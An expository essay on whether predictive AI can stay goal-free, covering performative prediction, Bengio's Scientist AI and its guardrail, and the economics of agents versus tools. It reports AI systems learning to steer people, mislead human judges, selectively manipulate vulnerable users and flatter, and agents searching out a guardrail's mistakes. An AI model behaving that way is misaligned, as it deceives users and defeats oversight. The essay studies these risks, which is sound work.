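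## Whether a self-learning predictor can stay without goals

Christiano expected an AI to have goals mainly when its training rewards it across many situations. Developers could try to avoid this by building a tool that only makes predictions and learns from records, as a weather model can. But software for unforeseen tasks has to be self-learning, meaning it keeps improving from new data without a programmer rewriting it. Once people rely on its predictions, the new data includes the effects of earlier predictions. Whether the software still only predicts then depends on how its training treats those effects.

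### A forecast for two roads

Suppose a town has two roads to the city, and an app forecasts the travel time on each. Nearly all drivers take whichever road has the shorter forecast. The coast road always takes 40 minutes. The valley road takes 20 minutes on half of mornings and 40 on the other half, so it averages 30. In winter, the council clears snow from the valley road only if enough people use it, and the drive takes 60 minutes when there is snow on the road.

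The developers could train the app once, on last winter's records. Roadworks slowed the valley road to 50 minutes that winter, so the app would forecast 50 minutes for the valley road and 40 for the coast road. The roadworks have since finished, so drivers who follow the forecast may be taking the slower road. But the app learns nothing from what they do, and its forecast would be the same if nobody had installed it.

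If the developers instead retrain the app every week on the latest records, the mistake comes true. The forecast of 50 minutes sends nearly everyone along the coast, so the council stops clearing the valley road, and the few people who still drive it need 60 minutes. Retraining on their records raises the forecast to 60, which is now correct. If the first forecast had been 30 minutes, drivers would have used the valley road, the council would have cleared it, and that forecast would also have come true. Retraining reinforces whichever outcome the first forecast led to and isn't biased toward either one.

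Finally, suppose the developers use reinforcement learning and the council now clears both roads every morning. The app tries different forecasts, and training strengthens those followed by small errors, measured on the road each driver took. An honest forecast of 30 minutes for the valley sends drivers that way, where it is always wrong by 10 minutes. A false forecast of 45 minutes for the valley sends them along the coast, where the forecast of 40 is exactly right. Even if one driver in twenty does the opposite of what the app suggests, the average error is 0.75 minutes with the false forecast and 9.5 with the honest one. Training therefore teaches the app to send people along a road that is slower on average, because their journeys are easier to predict there.

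The retrained app and the rewarded app can both keep drivers on the coast road, so a tester who saw only their forecasts might not be able to tell them apart. They respond differently once the council starts clearing the valley road. The few drivers there record shorter times, and retraining corrects the first app's forecast, but the rewarded app's training works against the correction. If drivers stopped believing the rewarded app's travel times, training would strengthen anything else it did that kept them on the coast road, such as warning about accidents. Under Soares's behavioural definition, the rewarded app would want drivers on the coast road, although its developers scored it only for accuracy.

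### Predictions that change the data

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem its general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if making it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts that a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on that data:

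```
PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), for z drawn from D(θ)
```

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first model's deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. The retrained app reaches a stable forecast. The rewarded app moves towards the optimal forecast, which minimizes this risk but is bad for the drivers.

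Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is suitably smooth and bowl-shaped and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. The town has two self-confirming forecasts because its data respond too strongly. Changing the forecast by one minute can move almost every driver to the other road.

Developers can also reward steering by accident. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using a simple game in which one option gives more reward now but lowers the next reward. A learner trained only on the immediate reward should always take that option. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners began to give up the immediate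 gain, because this selection compared their results over many rounds. In a simulation of content recommendation, population-based training improved accuracy and also changed users' interests more.

A company could do this to the road app without reinforcement learning, for example by releasing slightly different versions in twenty towns and keeping the one with the smallest errors. If one version happened to exaggerate delays on unpredictable roads, the company would probably keep that one. Krueger and colleagues reduced the effect by moving learners between environments, so that a learner rarely benefited from changes it had caused.

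### Models trained on approval

Many language models receive rewards that depend on how people react to their answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge answers that models produced before and after training on human approval. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made people about 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer to difficult reading questions and about 18 points more likely to accept a faulty program.

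Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so tests on typical users would have missed the problem. The result shows that such training can produce selective manipulation, though real users may give a weaker signal than simulated ones.

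OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

In each case, the model influenced the person who was about to judge it, and nothing suggests that it was planning months ahead. But a model that only writes text can learn to steer people if it is trained on their reactions.

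### Separating facts from claims

The most developed attempt to avoid this is the Scientist AI. Its leading proponent is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who founded LawZero in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a system that explains the world instead of acting in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) stated the proposal mathematically. The system's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

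A predictor may acquire unwanted goals if it is trained on approval or other outcomes. It may also acquire them from human writing, because people write to persuade, deceive and get what they want, and a model that imitates their text may also learn to imitate their aims.

They would therefore rewrite the training data before training the Predictor on it, a step they call contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems would appear as facts. Almost everything else would become a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, "The valley road is blocked" would become "a driver posted at 7:40 that the valley road is blocked", which is true even if the driver was lying.

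The Predictor must then explain why the driver posted the message, and it has to consider that the road may really be blocked. Suppose this happens on 10% of mornings. A given driver posts about a blockage 60% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. One post raises the probability of a blockage from 10% to 40%, and a second, independent post raises it to 80%. If the second driver merely copied the first, the probability should stay near 40%. A language model trained on the same posts would instead learn what drivers tend to write next.

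This calculation is an example of Bayesian updating. The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior:

```
P_n(statement) = P_0(statement | D_n)
```

P_0 is the prior, a set of initial probabilities that favours simpler causal explanations, and D_n is the fixed dataset of n records. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for every possible English statement, so a neural network learns to approximate it. A second component, the Explainer, can suggest relevant unobserved facts. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over the results. The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the Predictor checks its suggestions.

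Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the class of models and the data, and not on the effects the answers would have. An honest predictor can still be wrong. For example, if the data contain nothing about a new poison, the posterior may assign a high probability to the poison being safe.

No algorithm for contextualization exists yet, and the paper specifies only the requirements it must meet. Much depends on this step because most text would enter as claims and only a small part as facts. From this text, the Predictor must learn what "the road is blocked" means when nobody is claiming it, but it could instead learn something like "people would say that the road is blocked". The paper predicts that it will learn the factual meaning, because a single fact can explain many claims by different people. When an audience member at the talk *Disentangling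 Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio answered that the meaning of these unobserved statements might drift, and that he couldn't completely rule this out.

### Keeping consequences out of training

The Predictor's dataset stays fixed during training. Developers may penalise it for differing from the posterior, but they may not reward, rank or select it based on the actual or expected effects of its answers. This also prohibits choosing between saved versions of the network by their accuracy after release. Selection of this kind brought back the incentive to steer in Krueger's experiments.

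The Predictor still has to account for its own influence, or it would forecast badly whenever people acted on its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to be proved right. To avoid giving the Predictor the same incentive, Bengio and colleagues treat a released answer as an outside intervention. The Predictor learns to answer questions of the form "if the system released the number q, how likely would the event be?", and training sends no signal back through the effects of releasing q.

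Suppose a forecast of a traffic jam makes some drivers stay at home, so the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.5q when the app announces a chance of q. If it announces 20%, the actual chance is 80%. Only an announcement of 60% is accurate. When several announcements would be accurate, as with the valley road, ordinary code outside the Predictor chooses between them by a rule that people can read. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the rule could favour the answer that commits to the least about the future. They acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these "if released" questions is an open problem.

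The paper also defines consequence-invariance mathematically. Suppose we can relabel possible futures without changing the past or the prior probabilities. An invariant predictor gives matching answers before and after the relabelling, so it can't favour one of two futures that the prior treats alike. In one example, a counter moves left or right along a number line, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for a move to the right is self-fulfilling. A predictor could therefore push the counter towards +5 and still be accurate. Invariance rules that out, because the predictor would have to push equally hard towards −5. It doesn't rule out steering towards zero, which stays in the same place when left and right are swapped.

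According to the paper, the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are. The coast road and the valley road are not symmetric, since one has steady travel times and the other doesn't. Relabelling them would change the probabilities, so symmetry does little to protect those drivers. They would have to rely on the rule against rewarding consequences.

That rule covers a single training run. Observations made after release may enter the next run's dataset as ordinary records, so the Scientist AI would learn from its own effects, as the retrained road app does. It should learn more intelligently than the app, because it can represent the council's decision as a result of the forecast. But people would have to be strict about what they change between runs. A company would be selecting for consequences again if it scrapped a version because customers disliked its forecasts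 and adjusted the design until they stopped complaining.

### A guardrail that withholds answers

A disinterested Predictor would help a poisoner as readily as a doctor, so Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail. People first define a harmful event. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of that event if it releases the answer and if it gives no answer. It converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would increase the log-odds by at least a threshold α.

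In LawZero's example of this, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the user receives no prediction. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the number would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

Small increases in risk can add up. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 1.1% adds about 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, which is below a threshold of 0.5. If fifty answers each added 0.1 to the log-odds of the same harm, its chance would rise from 1% to about 60%, even though every answer had passed the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that anyone deploying the system must check or assume that the whole sequence of answers is safe. They also assume that saying nothing is the cautious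 choice, which may not be true for an ambulance service.

### The safety bound

The guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so it fails if the Predictor underestimates the harm of actions the guardrail should block. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces such a Predictor.

People first choose a harmful event H, for example that the system copies itself to an outside server to escape oversight. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. The probabilities in this definition come from the posterior. Next, we sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to how far their answers are, overall, from the posterior. The theorem says that at every step t of training,

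```
ν_t(dangerous Predictors) ≤ C_bad × R_shell
```

Here ν_t is the probability distribution over the Predictors that training may have produced by step t. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within any band. If in every band at most one random network in a billion is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1 and therefore uninformative.

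The proof takes only a few lines, because the overall share is a weighted average of the shares in the bands. The result depends mainly on the assumptions that dangerous Predictors are rare and that training doesn't concentrate on them. The authors say neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice.

The theorem covers only hidden goals within the Predictor, or errors that amount to the same thing. It excludes ordinary mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, agents that people build on top of the Predictor, interactions between several Predictors, and a prior or dataset that someone has rigged. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. It also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is true of the training objective at best,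 since a guardrail that withholds answers makes the system less useful.

### How rare dangerous predictors are

Bengio explained rarity with the game of Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a player must find about a hundred of them in a row, random play succeeds with probability 10^−200. The 2026 paper has a similar example about a chatbot that gradually harms its users' mental health. To let this happen, a guardrail might have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and was independent of the others, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000.

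According to the paper, this number is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because the calculation does assume independence. If one random Predictor in a million rated flattery as harmless in every conversation, that single fault could cause all 10,000 errors, and about one Predictor in a million would be dangerous.

The paper's appendix has a more careful argument. Suppose a Predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with 1,000 dimensions, only 10 of which matter for the harm. On average, 1% of the squared error falls in those 10. By the paper's formula, the chance that at least 10% does is below 10^−31. A real Predictor would have vastly more dimensions, which makes the chance smaller still. However, this assumes that errors spread evenly, and the paper warns that the advantage can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions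 where the loss barely changes. That could easily happen if questions about an unusual harm make up a tiny part of training. The paper therefore requires training to give safety questions substantial weight.

Go also shows why the rarity of dangerous networks before training isn't enough for safety. Random networks almost never play well, yet AlphaGo Zero became extremely strong because its training rewarded winning. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and the plan relies on training to find one. The safety argument therefore depends on C_bad, that is, on whether training for accuracy also pushes networks towards danger.

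Bengio and colleagues argue that training shouldn't select for dangerous Predictors, since nothing in the training signal identifies them. This is plausible if the danger is unrelated to accuracy. The argument is weaker if networks that learn internal search do better on hard questions, because such search is one way to coordinate thousands of errors. They reply that coordinated errors would still raise the loss, and that the Explainer should make much of the reasoning visible. They admit that a network might hold beliefs that never appear in words.

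Researchers could test part of this by training many small Predictors, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but the search could not prove the claim because it might miss some. Researchers could also check whether features of training, such as update size, predict which Predictors are dangerous.

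### What LawZero has built

The 2026 paper does not report a trained Predictor, and it leaves several assumptions for future experiments to check. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026), which described the Scientist AI as still in development. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

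LawZero's products may differ from the system in the theorem. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a guardrail that people could attach to existing models. A member of the team also hopes to build LawZero's methods into other companies' existing models. The theorem concerns a Predictor that starts from a random network and trains only on contextualized data. A version made by retraining an existing language model might be useful, and the researchers behind the theorem think it could provide evidence for their approach, but the theorem's bound would not apply to it.

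### Competing without acting

A system that never acts may also learn more slowly. Suppose two theories about a drug fit all the existing data equally well, but one predicts that it will work and the other predicts that it won't. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that the Scientist AI would average their predictions without seeking more evidence, because it has no drive to resolve its uncertainty. An agent in charge of a laboratory could run an experiment to decide between the theories.

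People could run experiments instead of the Predictor, and ask it which experiment would be most informative. Bengio and colleagues also allow ordinary code around the Predictor to search databases and run simulations, as long as this only improves the answer to the current question. If a trained component chooses the searches, its developers must define success as better prediction and not as any effect in the world. This setup should be enough for much scientific and analytical work. It doesn't help a customer who wants software to book a venue, negotiate with a supplier and change the plan when the supplier cancels.

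In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio proposed using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that monitors untrusted agents and rejects dangerous actions. It would need to predict harm well enough and fast enough to keep up with the agents, which is commercially easier than replacing them. But the agents would still exist, and the world's safety would depend on how reliably the guardrail stopped them.

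### Putting the agency back

Tallinn warned Karnofsky in 2011 that a small "master" program could turn a predictor into an agent. With the Scientist AI, the program only needs to query the Predictor for the probability that each possible action will achieve the goal, and then take the action with the highest probability.

The Predictor has no goals here, but the whole system is an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept this but argue that it is still an improvement, because the goal would be in code that people can read rather than hidden in a network. They are clearly right about a program that short, since anyone can find the goal and change it.

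The advantage shrinks if the list of possible actions comes from a language model with learned goals of its own, which the paper allows as long as the guardrail checks the actions. The Predictor could even serve as the language model. Someone could ask it how likely each possible next word is in a message from a skilled hacker, pick a likely one and repeat. The paper notes that ordinary next-word prediction can be recovered from its system, as evidence that the system loses no ability. Fornasiere and colleagues would prevent members of the public from asking how agents behave, but whoever runs the system can remove that filter.

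A scaffold that searches through many actions will also find the Predictor's mistakes. According to the accuracy argument, confident errors become rare among the questions people typically ask, but some will remain. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. An agent that proposes 10,000 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, and it may do better by learning which harmful actions the guardrail tends to approve. Bengio said that developers would have to design agents not to exploit the guardrail this way, and that he had plans for this.

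The goal may also be flawed. If the scaffold's goal is to shorten the hospital's recorded wait, an honest Predictor will correctly predict that the extra tests would shorten it, and the program will choose them. The guardrail will block them only if somebody has included patients becoming sicker in its definition of harm.

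## The economic argument that agents displace tools

A predictor without goals will make people safer only if companies use it in place of agents. According to the fifth premise of the case against tool AI, they won't, because agents are worth more to them. This claim rests on commercial pressure toward both generality and autonomy. Developers can sell one general system for many tasks, and customers save time and wages when nobody has to approve each step.

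Generality and autonomy don't always go together. A taxi company wants software that can drive without a human, but doesn't need it to do anything else. A law firm may want an AI adviser that can answer any legal question, but never let it sign anything. Economic pressure towards generality can turn a tool into a general planner while people still make every decision, whereas pressure towards autonomy removes people from those decisions.

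### The cost of many specialists

Economies of scope exist when one producer can supply several products together for less than separate producers could. Suppose it costs 100 units to train a general model and 5 units to train a specialist for one task, and that both do the task equally well. The costs are equal at 20 tasks. At 200 tasks, the specialists cost 1,000 units and the general model still costs 100. The tasks can come from different customers, so a developer doesn't need a single customer with 200 of them.

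A general model also makes small tasks worthwhile. Nobody would spend 5 units on a specialist for a job worth 2, but adding that job to an existing general model costs almost nothing. Many of the requests the travel program couldn't handle were too rare to justify their own procedures.

The comparison changes if the general model needs extra work for each task or costs more to run. If adapting it costs 1 unit per task, it is cheaper only when it covers more than 25 tasks. If each use costs 0.001 units more than with a specialist, a specialist pays for itself after 5,000 uses. We should therefore expect specialists to remain in use for constant jobs, such as screening card payments, while general models take over the many occasional ones. Specialists also remain in use where they are much better, as with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

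A model that only outputs answers can provide all of these savings. Drexler's services could also provide them if developers built many narrow products on one general model. Economies of scope help explain why developers make AI general, but not why anyone would let it act.

### The cost of keeping people in the loop

Gwern Branwen took up that question in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. One of his two arguments starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which only some of the steps get faster. Suppose people take a share h of the time at first, and the machine's part then becomes s times faster. The whole process speeds up by a factor of

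```
1 / ( h + (1 − h)/s )
```

If people take up half of a process's time, a better machine can never make the process more than twice as fast. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, in which firms compete to buy and sell within fractions of a second.

| People's share of the time at first | Machine 2 times faster | Machine 10 times faster | Machine 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
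| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The pressure to remove people grows as the machine improves. Removing them entirely speeds up the process by a further factor of 1 + hs/(1 − h), where h is the share of the original time that people take and s is how many times faster the machine has become. If people take half the time at first, this factor is 2 with the original machine, 11 with one ten times faster and 101 with one a hundred times faster.

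Removing people also creates risks. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out a large number of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Branwen was not surprised, since no firm in that business could put many people between its software and the market and stay profitable.

Amdahl's law limits how quickly a process can make one decision. Most businesses care more about how many decisions they can make in a year, and they can hire several reviewers to work at once. Suppose an insurer's software takes one minute to assess a claim and a reviewer takes nine. Customers who expect to wait a week won't notice the nine minutes. But reviewing 100,000 claims a year takes 15,000 hours, or about nine full-time employees. If the insurer sends only the most doubtful 5% of claims to a person, review takes less than half of one employee's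 time. Many companies will probably reach autonomy by reviewing a smaller share of decisions each year.

Human reviewers can also make the results worse. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

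A reviewer who catches half of a machine's errors might also overrule 2% of its correct decisions. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, review cuts the error rate to 6.8%. If it is wrong only 2% of the time, review raises the rate to about 3%. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a company may want to keep a reviewer who adds small errors but prevents a disaster.

Wages give companies a further reason to prefer agents. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues that companies will pay far more to replace a worker than to help one. A tool that makes an employee on $60,000 a year 20% more productive is worth up to about $12,000 a year to the employer, while a system that does the whole job is worth up to $60,000.

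### Choosing what to compute and what to learn

Branwen also argues that a system learns and predicts better when it can choose what to compute and which data to gather. This would matter even to a customer who only wanted good predictions.

Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a glue fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Testing at every degree takes about 1,000 tests. A system that chooses each test based on the last result can start at 500 degrees and halve the range each time, which takes ten tests. Locating the temperature a thousand times more precisely would take a thousand times as many tests at fixed intervals, but only ten more if the system chooses each one. The advantage is smaller when the results are noisy or the glue has no single point of failure, but statisticians have found large gains from choosing data in many problems with such complications.

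Branwen finds similar choices at every level of AI. A network can concentrate on part of an input and compute for longer on hard cases. Other software can choose the examples it trains on or search for a better network design. Some systems also learn by acting. A robot arm trained only on recordings of random movements will probably never encounter a successful grip, but one that tries its best guess and adjusts can improve. AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.

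YouTube, for example, replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning, which accounted for how recommendations affect later viewing. The work's lead author called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. He also said that YouTube could now "lead the users toward a different state". The new system earned its reward partly by changing what people watched, rather than only forecasting it.

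Branwen doubts that even Google Maps is a tool. Google has an incentive to test versions of the app on its users and keep those that people use most, which could favor versions that steer users, as with the road app. But drivers still make each decision, so Maps remains a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

Most of Branwen's examples show the value of letting a system choose, which doesn't always require autonomy. A network that concentrates on part of a picture changes nothing outside the computer, and self-play takes place inside a simulated game. The glue system could name the next temperature and leave the engineer to run the test. The engineer would have to return to the system ten times but would still avoid 990 tests. Autonomy is much more valuable when learning takes thousands of rounds in the physical world, or when each action must follow the last within a second, as with the robot arm.

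### Whether an agent can always act as a tool

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can work as a tool by choosing only to report, and it can also act whenever acting would help. Its best available result is therefore never worse than a tool's.

The best possible agent does at least as well as the best possible tool, because adding options can't lower a maximum, but training may not find that agent. Branwen acknowledges that the proof assumes enough data for the agent to learn when to stop acting, and enough time for the gains from experimenting to outweigh the losses.

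That cost can be large. Suppose an online shop lets its software either report to the manager or take one of nine actions. Compared with reporting, eight of the actions lose $50 each time and the ninth earns $5. If the software tries each action 20 times, it loses $7,900 while learning which one works, and it must then take the ninth action another 1,580 times to earn the money back. A shop that expects to make only 500 such decisions would do better to buy a tool that just reports.

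The proof also compares the two systems only by their scores, and some of an agent's extra options may let it exploit flaws in the score. As an agent, for example, the hospital's planner could order the extra tests without persuading the managers.

Customers may also value a system because it cannot act. A payroll program with no access to email can't email anyone's salary details to the wrong person, and the company can confirm this by checking what the program is connected to. The company can't get the same assurance about an agent that has access to email but has learned not to use it. The tool may therefore be worth more, even if the agent would have behaved the same way.

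### Two model economies

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimated how much an entire economy might gain from agents. The report, published by the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI consists of narrow systems that only assist people. In Agent World, AI can fully replace workers and researchers, and companies can make as many copies as their computers will run. In both, output Y depends on physical capital K, the level of technology A and the number of human workers H:

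```
Tool World:   Y = K^0.35 × [ A × H ]^0.65
Agent World:  Y = K^0.35 × [ A × (H + ωN) ]^0.65
```

Sytsma assumes that one AI agent can match the output of between 1 and 10 human workers. Doubling the effective workforce raises output by 57%, even if capital and technology stay the same. Adding agents equivalent to nine times the human workforce would multiply output by about 4.5.

The human workforce grows by less than 1% a year in both worlds. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has, and hardware gets 15% cheaper every year until its price reaches a floor. Technology improves through research, which becomes harder as knowledge accumulates. AI tools make each human researcher as productive as 1.1 to 1.9 researchers without them. Agents can do research by themselves, and each does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers.

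Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 its GDP was on average about 3.6 times larger, although the report also gives this figure as three or nearly four. A few simulations with explosive growth raise the average. Compounding the median growth rates for 20 years gives an economy only about 1.7 times larger. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the simulations, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

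Sytsma calls Agent World's advantage "unsurprising" because the model ties Tool World to the growth of the human population and doesn't place that limit on Agent World. The gap therefore follows largely from how the two worlds are defined.

The model also gives tools a very limited role. They speed up research but don't directly help an accountant or a nurse get more done. Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% in various occupations and tasks. If half of all workers became 14% more productive, output would rise by about 4.5% under the production formula, which is more than the 3% that Tool World gains from AI in 20 years.

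Tool World differs from Agent World in generality and autonomy, because its tools are narrow as well as passive. The 3.8-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much an economy would lose if it had general advisers but left the decisions to people. That economy would probably fall somewhere between the two, but we can't tell where from the model.

The report assumes that agents are safe, that they can substitute perfectly for people and that the economy adjusts without friction. Sytsma acknowledges that studies of present-day AI suggest it complements human work, in which case a shortage of people would still hold back Agent World. Since the model contains no disasters, he estimated how much Tool World's unmodelled benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth to make up for its slower growth through 2045. They would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times annual GDP, depending on attitudes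 to risk.

If people would give up 50 years of GDP to avoid a catastrophe, then on a simple calculation Tool World would be better once it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Counting the decades after 2045 raises the required benefit to between 2.4 and 7.7 times annual GDP, which is equivalent to a reduction of 4.8 to 15.4 percentage points.

A company that deploys an agent keeps much of the profit but bears only a small part of any risk the agent creates. It may therefore choose an agent even when a tool would be better for society.

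### Predictors and passive software

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputed Branwen's claim that systems need agency to become intelligent, citing GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. He estimated that 99.9% of its training computation went into learning to predict the next word in a fixed collection of text, and a light adaptation then turned it into a chatbot. He called the predictor an "intelligence forklift" because it supplies most of the capability for whatever people build on top of it.

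Barak argued that a model can't take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. At one second per action, 3.6 trillion actions in a row would take about 114,000 years, while training on stored text is far quicker. He expected tools and agents to specialise, with large static predictors supplying most of the intelligence. He didn't claim that people should always stay in the loop or that nobody would build agents.

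This is a good reply to the claim that only agents can become very intelligent, but it is much weaker evidence that tools will survive in the market. If the last 0.1% of the computation turns a predictor into an agent, anyone who has trained the predictor can get the agent with about 0.1% more computation. Developers also now use much more reinforcement learning than they did for GPT-3.5, so prediction probably accounts for a smaller share of the computation.

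Another critic observed that most software has stayed passive. Spreadsheets and word processors do nothing until somebody uses them, and agents haven't driven them out of the market. Even the owners of automated trading software don't want it to be too independent, because it might lose their money or break the law.

People still use passive software partly because they often want to do the task themselves. Someone writing a letter or building a budget is usually still working out what to say or how much to spend. But spreadsheets became standard when no program could do an accountant's job, so we can't infer from their continued use what companies will choose once a program can.

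### What mistakes cost

A company's decision to keep a reviewer depends on how much mistakes cost it. Suppose a review costs $5, the software makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 decisions, and the reviewer catches 80% of them. The company then spends $6,250 on review for each mistake it prevents. A shop that issues $50 refunds will drop the reviewer, while a bank that sends million-dollar payments will keep one. If the software becomes ten times more reliable, preventing a mistake costs $62,500, and companies will also stop reviewing some decisions with higher stakes.

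Liability law also affects the calculation. If a company has to pay for only a tenth of the harm it causes, it saves money by dropping the reviewer even where a typical mistake does $60,000 of damage. Full liability would make it worthwhile to keep the reviewer.

People also have an advantage on long tasks. If software gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will complete a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time. Mistakes may also cluster, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. A bad update could cause a thousand errors in one morning, and an insurer will charge more to cover that than to cover a thousand errors spread over a year.

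Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about correlated failures may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". This is a reasonable conclusion about the direction of the pressure, but it leaves open how strong it is in any particular industry and whether the law can outweigh it.

### Limiting the combination

Aguirre and his colleague Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, want governments to make the most dangerous systems unattractive or illegal. On Keep the Future Human, a website for his essay on the subject, Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) similarly proposes measuring performance, generality and autonomy separately. Aguirre and Tegmark go further by basing policy on the combination.

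In a Lisbon talk reported in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), Tegmark said that tool AI could create an inspiring future without AGI, which he called "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, an AI-generated summary of a talk he gave a year later, he counted systems with one or two of the three properties as controllable tools, such as self-driving cars. He therefore uses "tool" more broadly than Karnofsky does.

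Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* gives examples of systems that are high on only one property. They appear here with two combinations of properties for comparison.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that bids in auctions | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | High |
| Expert adviser on any subject | Low | High | High |
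| AGI | High | High | High |

Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, making their developers pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Everyone involved in producing the system would share the liability, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Developers could qualify for ordinary liability rules by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive. He would also cap the total computation used for a system at 10^27 operations, which was more than anyone had used when he wrote.

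The liability rules would counter the pressures Branwen describes. A company that removed the last reviewer from a general and highly capable system would save wages but take on a potentially enormous legal risk. The proposal would mean giving up some possible benefits, and Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would arrive later, but he thinks people would still get almost everything they want from AI.

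The expert adviser, which is as general and intelligent as AGI but only answers questions, is the hardest case for the scheme. Aguirre would permit it and expects "huge utility" from smart, general and passive oracles. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* likewise counts general-purpose AI as tool AI if it supports human decisions and remains under guaranteed control. But Aguirre also warns that any system with two of the scheme's properties is riskier and takes a major effort to manage.

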